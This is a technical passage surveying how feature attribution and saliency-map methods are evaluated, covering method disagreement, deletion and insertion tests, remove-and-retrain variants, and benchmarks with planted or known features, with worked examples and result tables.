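The proof relies on changing the model far from the input. Consider one feature with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1. One model is $f(t) = t$. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 at $t = 0.8$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $t = 1$. Completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both, yet a small increase in the feature raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behavior near the input, changing the function elsewhere can produce any attribution.

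Increasing a feature with positive importance therefore may not raise the score, and the model may still use a feature with zero importance, including a shortcut such as a hospital's mark. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the results. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, since integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both of the theorem's requirements.

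The theorem is about the worst case, so real models might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to answer both questions. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence about saliency maps than it seems, because the experiment tested single pixels and people read maps by region. The theorem itself, however, extends to groups of features.

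Despite the theorem, all these methods give the right answer for linear models, and the gradient gives the right answer for a sufficiently tiny change in a feature. For larger changes, one can run the model many times with different values of the feature. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output can't change faster than the input. That is a lot of computing for one question, but it answers the question directly. The theorem also doesn't make the attributions wrong as statements about contributions relative to a baseline. In that sense, a value of 1 is correct for both models above.

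### Why methods disagree on one prediction

In practice, most people encounter these problems when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into this. The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, but they did expect the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest is the overlap between the $k$ highest-ranked features of explanations $A$ and $B$:

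$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both rankings. If one method's top three features are age, prior crimes and length of stay, in that order, and another's are prior crimes, age and sex, feature agreement is ⅔ and rank agreement is 0.

One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a Shapley method, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and the Shapley method ranked a few large segments, while the other two ranked individual pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

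Krishna and colleagues mostly measure disagreement between methods rather than trace its causes, but one pattern they found has a clear explanation. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. They disagreed because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect per unit of change, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline.

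Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. For example, suppose income is measured as the distance from the average, and the score for refusing a loan is −2 times income. An applicant one unit below average has a gradient of −2 and a gradient times input of 2. The gradient is negative because more income would make refusal less likely, and the product is positive because this applicant's low income made refusal more likely. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against the refusal, and called this a clear disagreement, but it need not be one if the two methods measure different things.

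Other disagreements come from real faults, such as a saturated unit or an output for an impossible patient. Users can seldom tell which kind of disagreement they are seeing. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, in 86% of the answers people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know.

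*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Agreement may spare users some confusion, but it is not evidence that a map is correct. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, guided backpropagation and LRP produced very similar maps because both were partly copying the image. A user who relied on agreement among such methods would become more confident in a map that hardly depends on the class.

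## Deletion and insertion tests

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that a saliency map is correct, but an evaluator can also check the map against the model directly. A deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's score falls. An insertion test starts with every part removed, restores the parts in the same order and records how quickly the score rises. Neither test requires knowing in advance which parts of the image the model should use. However, both run the model on images with large parts missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

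### The procedure

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two tests their usual form. With random orders added for comparison, deletion works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by attribution.
2. Record the score of the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a baseline value and record the score again.
4. Continue until every patch is gone.
5. Plot the score against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.
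6. Repeat the test many times with the patches in random order, and average the areas.

If there are $n$ patches and $s_k$ is the score after removing $k$ of them, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

Suppose a chest X-ray has four patches: the left lung, the right lung, the heart and the corner with the hospital's mark. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B is map A with every value multiplied by −1, so it ranks them in reverse.

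| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A lower area is better in the deletion test, so map A does better than map B. If random orders average 0.46, map A is better than chance and map B is worse. The first checks could not distinguish these two maps, but the deletion test does so after removing only the first patch.

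The same scores give the insertion curves if the baseline value stays the same. Restoring patches in map A's order gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, an area of 0.55, while map B's order gives an area of 0.375. A higher area is better for insertion, so map A again does better. The two tests need not agree, because they extend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which can disagree when features are redundant. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive that each area determines the other when both tests use the same baseline value, but in their formula deletion removes the least important pixels first, and the result does not hold for the usual order.

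Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to compare their method, RISE, with others. RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the score high. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The comparison doesn't include a random order, so readers can't tell how much better than chance 0.123 is. RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero, which may give RISE an advantage over methods that never alter the image.

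### Choices that change the result

Small patches can test fine detail, but a network can often fill in a small gap from its surroundings. Large patches remove the evidence more thoroughly but blur the distinction between a lesion and the tissue next to it. A sensible size also depends on the map's resolution. Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid has only 49 values, so if patches are smaller than a cell, interpolation determines their order within each cell. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) removed single pixels because using larger patches requires an assumption about the size of the features. Their images were only 32 pixels wide, so each pixel covered 0.1% of the image, roughly as much as a 9 by 9 patch of an ordinary test photograph.

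The baseline has to remove evidence without adding any. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant color for deletion, because a good classifier can recognize an object from the coarse detail that blurring leaves behind. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a sharp region on a plain canvas can look like a new object. An oval region, for example, might make the classifier see a balloon. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average color of the training images for both tests, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses blur for both. Using the same baseline for both tests makes the two curves easier to compare, but either baseline can represent missing evidence poorly.

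Møller and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on one classifier. Their score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Blur | Zeros | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.261 | 0.466 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

The order of the methods stays the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from about 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Ra-NEM is Møller and colleagues' own method, a network that learns to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. They trained it with these same three fillings, so its win in all three columns is not independent evidence that its maps are faithful. The low similarity between its maps and those from a randomized model is better evidence, because they did not train it for this.

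The evaluator also has to decide which class's score to record. To explain the model's output, this should be the class the model predicted for the intact image, even if the prediction changes as patches are removed. The correct class is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know where the model finds evidence of a disease, but if the model missed the disease, the curve starts low and has little room to fall. The type of score matters too. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) used probabilities that add up to one across classes for brain scans with one label each, and a separate probability for each class for photographs that can have several labels. Only the first kind of probability can fall just because another class's probability rose.

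Results are hard to average across images that start with different scores. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the scores so that the blank image counts as 0 and the intact image as 1. On this scale, the deletion areas of maps A and B become 0.34 and 0.56. If the model scores the blank and intact images almost equally, the rescaling divides by a tiny number and can magnify noise.

Evaluators can also choose between the full curve and only its first part, such as the first 30%. The first part is useful because people mostly look at the brightest regions of a map, and an image with 30% missing still resembles a real one. The full curve tests the entire ranking, but much of its area comes from nearly empty images. To test the claim that the marked region is needed for the score, the evaluator should stop once that region is gone. The two areas are on different scales, since a score that stayed at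 1 would give an area of 1.0 over the full curve but 0.3 over the first 30%.

### Retraining after removal

If the pneumonia score drops sharply when half of a film is blacked out, the black patches may have covered the evidence, or the model's output may be unreliable on half-black films. Comparing the map's deletion order with random orders helps, because random black patches also distort the model's output. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since a compact block of patches can distort the output more or less than the same number of scattered patches.

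In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed because the altered photographs were unlike those it had trained on.

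Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It computes maps for all training and test images, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means the maps identified informative pixels. They trained five networks for each method and level of removal, on three photograph datasets. The gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random.

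ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies only on the hospital's mark, and a map correctly highlights it. ROAR removes the mark from every film and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the lungs instead. Accuracy may barely fall, in which case the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They recommend removing different amounts to find where accuracy drops, but that does not reveal which of these features the original model used.

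One of Hooker and colleagues' own examples shows the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 first. When they removed features in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a source of noise, so the 12 are suppressor variables, and the best linear model uses them to cancel noise in the other four. The quick fall therefore at least partly reflected what the original model used. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the label than to checking what one classifier uses, and it cannot test an individual map.

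### Replacement that is harder to detect

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the blanked-out area. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new network then gets the label from the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the good map fails the test. Using small photographs, they also trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

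They describe the problem in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what an evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if the altered image doesn't reveal where the holes are. If every hole has the same color, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and the second remains as an error.

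Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes so that they are hard to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, weighting the four directly adjacent pixels 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When neighboring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add slight noise so that a network can't recognize the pattern. Rong and colleagues compared how eight explanation methods ranked under different versions of the test.

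| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, one fixed color | Rank correlation, noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

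When removed pixels were filled with a fixed color, the order of removal could change which method looked best. With interpolation, the rankings mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. More importantly, ROAD tests the original model rather than a retrained one. But interpolation is not neutral on every kind of image. If it fills a whole lung on a chest X-ray with smooth gray, the result may look like the cloudiness that indicates pneumonia.

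Both tests can favor compact highlights. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps of several methods without using the image or the model. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, although they measured the accuracy of retrained networks in both cases. They also removed random pixels from bird photographs. A retrained network was 71% accurate with half of the pixels removed, but 28% accurate when a single random rectangle covered the same area, even though neither choice contained any information about the model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects. Part of these methods' success may therefore come from the shape of their highlights.

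Song and colleagues also prove that blurring can't add information about the model to a map. In their simplest case, the label equals the first of two features, and the original map marks one feature or the other, depending on the model. A replacement that always marks the first feature contains no information about the model but gets a better ROAR score, because the test then always removes the feature that equals the label. The proof doesn't show that blurred maps are generally less accurate, since averaging can cancel noise and improve the ranking of the pixels even though it discards information. The random rectangles are the stronger evidence against comparing raw scores. They suggest a simple control in which the random order removes regions of about the same size and shape as the map does.

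### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

Vision transformers can be tested without a replacement value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them. Attention masking blocks this exchange for the removed patches, so they can't influence the output and no artificial color enters the network. The method works only for transformers, and a network trained only on complete images may still respond oddly when patches are missing.

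Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three ordinary fillings on breast MRI scans. Each of the 1,022 samples in their dataset shows one breast with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer on 792 samples, used 114 for validation and tested seven explanation methods on the remaining 116. The table shows deletion areas for random order and four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine the network's attention weights with gradients.

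| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.008, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the difference was 0.176. The black value was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans, so a few black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were placed. Every area in the black column is close to one third, which supports this explanation, because the average over the three classes would be exactly one third if the model gave the same output for every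 blackened scan.

In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places whichever filling replaces the removed patches, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed. The filling had a much larger effect on whether any method looked better than chance than on the ranking. The top two methods also differ only slightly over the first 30% of the curve, with 0.110 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.117 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.173 for random order. GMAR, a related method, is hard to place because the paper reports about 0.41 for it in one table and 0.45 in another for what appears to be the same test.

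The study also shows why class-specific and class-agnostic maps should not be ranked together. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, while a map of raw attention weights shows where the network draws information from, whichever class that information favors. Deletion records the score of a single class, so a class-agnostic map scores worse for marking evidence that favors the others. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific map over the three classes, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which removed about four-fifths of its advantage over random order. Two methods that use only attention had areas of 0.407 and 0.413. Class-specific information therefore accounts for much of Grad-CAM's lead, though the exact share is uncertain because the averaged version also used absolute gradients.

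The model classified only 57% of the test samples correctly and detected only 53% of the malignant lesions. The test is still valid because a map can be faithful to a wrong prediction. But the low accuracy limits what the results show about other models, since a better classifier may rely on smaller regions, and a different method might then perform best. It is also a reason to be cautious about the example images. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, although their deletion areas differed considerably across the test set.

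### Whether the measures are reliable

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether different raters and different questionnaires give consistent results. They used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four explanation methods and an edge detector. Their main measure was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the score over successive pixel removals. They calculated it both with the most important pixels removed first, where a large fall is good, and with the least important removed first, where a small fall is good. They also measured the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in the score when only that pixel is removed.

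One check was whether a measure ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the images actually disagree, $D_{\text{actual}}$, with how much they would disagree if the rankings were random, $D_{\text{random}}$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose position was easier to predict. The correlation measure never exceeded 0.18.

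A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the measure is faulty, because one method may really work better on frogs and another on trucks. Either way, an evaluator can't use an average over thousands of images to decide which method to trust on the next one. For a single film, it is more informative to compare the map's area with the areas of, say, 100 random orders on that film.

The order of removal had a larger effect on the results. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input was the best method with one filling, and a Shapley method was the best with the other. When the least important were removed first, the edge detector, which ignores the model, was among the best, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low values to large plain areas, and filling these with the average color changes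 little. They suggest that gradient times input did badly because it gives negative values to evidence against the class, so those pixels are removed first. Removing them should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On images with a confidence of 80% or less, the methods with negative values did better than random.

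Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the measures with each other across images, separately for each method. The correlations between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. If the two tests agreed, the correlations should be negative, because a good map causes a large fall in the score in the first test and a small fall in the second. Some images' scores probably fall easily whichever pixels are removed, which could hide differences in the quality of the maps. Subtracting each image's random-order result before calculating the correlations would reduce this effect. The study covers only one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

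Newer results are somewhat more encouraging. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different measures rank explanation methods for models that read documents. AOPC, sufficiency and three other measures correlated strongly, while infidelity did not correlate with any of them. This makes sense because infidelity also penalizes errors in the size of the attributions. The strong correlations may also come from shared mistakes, since most of these measures alter the input in similar ways. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies one such mistake in tests of language models. These tests remove more information for some explanation methods than for others, so the scores need a correction for the expected loss before they are compared.

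More measures and more agreement still can't establish which saliency map of an ordinary photograph is correct. Tomsett and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by generating images from rules so that they would know the correct map. This was possible only with very simple models, and the results did not predict what they later found with a larger network and real photographs.

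## Tests on data where the right answer is known

When evaluators can't tell which saliency map of an ordinary photograph is correct, they can build the data or the model so that part of the answer is known, and score the map against that part. They can use a model simple enough to read, generate data from rules they wrote, or plant a feature in real images that the network has to use.

These tests differ in what they reveal about the model. A readable formula shows everything the model does. Rules for generating data show which features carry information about the label, but a network may ignore some of them and may use other features only to cancel noise. A well-planted feature is certain to affect the network's output, although the rest of the image may affect it too.

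### Models simple enough to read

A transparent model is most useful for finding mistakes in software. For $f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $(1, 6)$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero should return $(2, 3)$. A program that returns $(1, 1.5)$ includes the extra factor of one half from the misprinted formula. The test takes seconds, but it can't show how well a method works on a deep network.

A readable formula doesn't always settle which map is right, either. Gjølbye and colleagues use an example with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a noise term $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove the noise from the other two features:

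$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

Its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so $x_3$ gets the largest value even though it is a suppressor variable with no relation to the label. Gjølbye and colleagues count this as a false positive, and they found that LIME and a Shapley method also gave $x_3$ substantial importance. Yet the gradient describes the formula correctly, since a small rise in $x_3$ alone raises $f$ by three times as much. The evaluator has to decide before the test whether the right answer is about the model or about the data. Benchmarks differ on this, so their scores are easy to misread.

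### A planted feature in real images

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) plant a feature as follows:

1. Take images of two classes. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random, so nothing already in the images helps to predict them.
2. Alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
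3. Record the region $R$ of all pixels that the alteration could affect in either class.
4. Train a new network and measure its accuracy on fresh images.
5. Compute the maps and measure how much of the attribution falls inside the region:

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

The region in step 3 has to cover both classes because a network can use the absence of a mark. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a map that highlighted the empty top edge would then be correct.

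High accuracy shows that the network uses the planted feature, because without that feature a classifier's expected accuracy is at most the larger of $r$ and $1 - r$. With random labels and 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is about $10^{-44}$, and the probability of reaching 60% is about 0.003.

A more familiar way to prove that a network uses a feature is to remove the feature and see whether performance falls. *Feature salience* describes networks trained on pictures in which 80% of dogs but 20% of cats had a watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures, 0.86 on pictures without watermarks, and 0.79 on pictures where watermarks were equally common for cats and dogs. The fall shows that the networks used the watermark, but they were clearly using the animals as well. Zhou and colleagues' random labels prevent the animals from contributing to accuracy.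 They checked an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds, and found that a network trained on it did well with either the background or the animal alone. The benchmark's designers had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on photographs of easily confused bird species, with random labels and one of five alterations: blur, darkening, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Ideally, nearly all the attribution for these networks would fall in the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP, which on average placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. The maps were better at highlighting the relevant region when a watermark was present than when it was absent.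 As accuracy rose during training, SHAP placed more of its attribution on watermarks, but the other combinations of method and alteration showed a weak trend or none.

The target of nearly 100% is too strict, however. High accuracy shows that the planted feature determines the decision, but the score can still vary with everything else. Suppose the score is

$$f(x) = 10\,m + 0.05\,(b_1 + \dots + b_{100}),$$

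where $m$ is 1 or −1 depending on the mark, and the 100 background pixels $b_i$ range from −1 to 1. The background can never change the sign of the score, so the classifier is always right. Yet the gradient is 10 for the mark and 0.05 for each background pixel, which gives the mark only 67% of the total. That map is exactly correct. An evaluator who gets a disappointing share should swap in backgrounds from other images and see how much the logit moves before blaming the map.

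If $r$ is above 0.5, the original content is informative too, and the share of attribution that the planted feature should receive is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues derive a share from Shapley values by treating the planted feature and the original content as two players whose payoff is accuracy. For a perfect classifier, the planted feature's share of the credit is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. The share that SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but its share for the other alterations did not show this trend. This test is weaker than the one with random labels because credit for accuracy over a whole dataset need not match the attributions for single images.

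The procedure also works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. This may be partly because this kind of network mixes information between neighboring words before it computes attention. Even so, the attention weights would be no more useful for finding the words that mattered.

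Before using a method to explain a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. To do this for the hospital's mark, one would shuffle the pneumonia labels, add a token to the films now labeled positive, and train the same architecture again.

### Artificial birds with removable parts

With generated images, the evaluator can remove an object without leaving a hole. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species for *FunnyBirds*. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They removed a random number of parts from half of the training images, so the network is trained on birds with missing parts. This avoids the main weakness of deletion tests on photographs, which is that the altered images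 are unlike those the network was trained on.

Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution within each part and give three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** is high if the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, if removing them changes it, and if the map leaves out parts that make little difference.
- **Correctness** compares the attribution of each part with the fall in the logit when that part alone disappears. It is the average rank correlation, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation.
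- **Contrastivity** uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. The map for each species should favor the parts that belong to it. Guessing gives 0.5.

The table gives completeness, correctness and contrastivity, in that order, for four methods on three networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
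|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84, 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.67 |

The methods are weakest on correctness. Integrated gradients scored 0.59 on ResNet-50, equivalent to a rank correlation of only 0.18, and the best score in the table, 0.79, is equivalent to 0.58. These methods are much better at finding the parts that matter than at ranking them. The order of the methods also depends on the network. Grad-CAM is slightly ahead of integrated gradients on VGG16 but far behind on the transformer, where its contrastivity is no better than chance. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM beats RISE on completeness and contrastivity and nearly matches it on correctness,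 although RISE scored best on its inventors' deletion and insertion tests.

Low correctness scores are partly due to how correctness is measured. Removing one part at a time makes redundant parts look unimportant, as occlusion does. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the parts act separately, and that a list of attributions may be too crude a summary of the network. The overall scores can also be misleading. LIME averages only about 0.3 because Hesse and colleagues used it to mark regions as important or not, without ranking them, and entered zeros for the two scores that need a ranking.

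Correctness was still low when Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on the benchmark's ResNet-50 in *ConEx*. Their own method scored highest, at 0.64, but they gave it the five bird parts as its concepts, which is a large advantage in a test that scores parts. They measured a contrastivity of 0.68 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.78 in the original study, so details of the setup can matter as much as the choice between two methods.

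A benchmark can also change the right answer while keeping the image the same. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this with networks that answer questions about generated scenes. The map should highlight the cube when the question is about the cube's color, and the sphere when the question is about the sphere, so a method that outlines every object would do badly. The paper compares ten methods, and some of its findings contradict earlier comparisons.

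### Correlated backgrounds and whitening

FunnyBirds has no built-in reason for a network to use the background. XAI-TRIS does. Its images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, like pieces from Tetris, on a noisy background, and a classifier has to tell the patterns apart. For most of its tasks, an image is

$$x = \alpha\,a + (1 - \alpha)\,G\eta,$$

where $a$ is the shape, $\eta$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shape, and $G$ either leaves the noise alone or smooths it. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar. A network can then estimate the noise under a shape from the pixels beside it and subtract it, which turns those background pixels into suppressors.

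The benchmark scores maps in two ways. Precision is the share of the shape's pixels that are among the highest-ranked ones, so it is 0.75 if three of the shape's four pixels are among them. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to move all the attribution onto the shape, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If a fifth of the attribution on an 8 by 8 image has to move five pixels, the work is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The score divides this by the longest possible distance, 9.9, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives $1 - 1/9.9$, or about 0.90.

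*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) found that precision tended to be lower on smoothed backgrounds. In earlier work on the benchmark, simple edge detectors sometimes outperformed explanation methods. Both scores count any importance outside the shape as an error, even if the network uses those pixels to cancel noise. A low score therefore means that a map is a poor guide to where the class information is, but the map may still represent the network correctly.

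Clark and colleagues tested whether it helps to whiten the data, which means replacing the features with mixtures of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They applied five whitening transformations, trained new networks on the transformed data and tested 16 explanation methods. Three closely related transformations brought average scores almost back to the level seen with unsmoothed backgrounds. The other two helped less, and the benefit varied considerably between explanation methods and networks.

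Their analysis of two features suggests why this is only a partial remedy. Let $x_1$ be the label (1 or −1) plus noise, and let $x_2$ be noise alone. If both noises have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best classifier uses $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. Of the five transformations, only partial regression, which subtracts from each feature what the other predicts, removes the suppressor from the classifier:

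$$x_1' = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 - 0.4\,x_1$$

The best classifier now needs only $x_1'$ and gives $x_2'$ a weight of zero. But $x_1'$ includes $x_2$, so the whole system still depends on $x_2$, and a map of the new features would not show this. Partial regression was also one of the two less effective transformations on the images, which have far more features to decorrelate. Whitening can make maps reflect the data more accurately, but those maps leave out some of what the whole system depends on. It also requires a new model, so it can't correct the map of a classifier already in use.

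### Conspicuous features

*Feature salience* tests whether saliency maps highlight a planted watermark even when it doesn't help the network tell the classes apart. The experiment used 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and three kinds of training data: watermarks mostly on dogs, watermarks on half of each, and no watermarks. The watermark is informative only in the first case. The researchers trained 25 networks on each kind of data and applied five saliency methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture.

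The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of the network's training data. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector and the raw pixel values, which don't use a network, produced a similar pattern.

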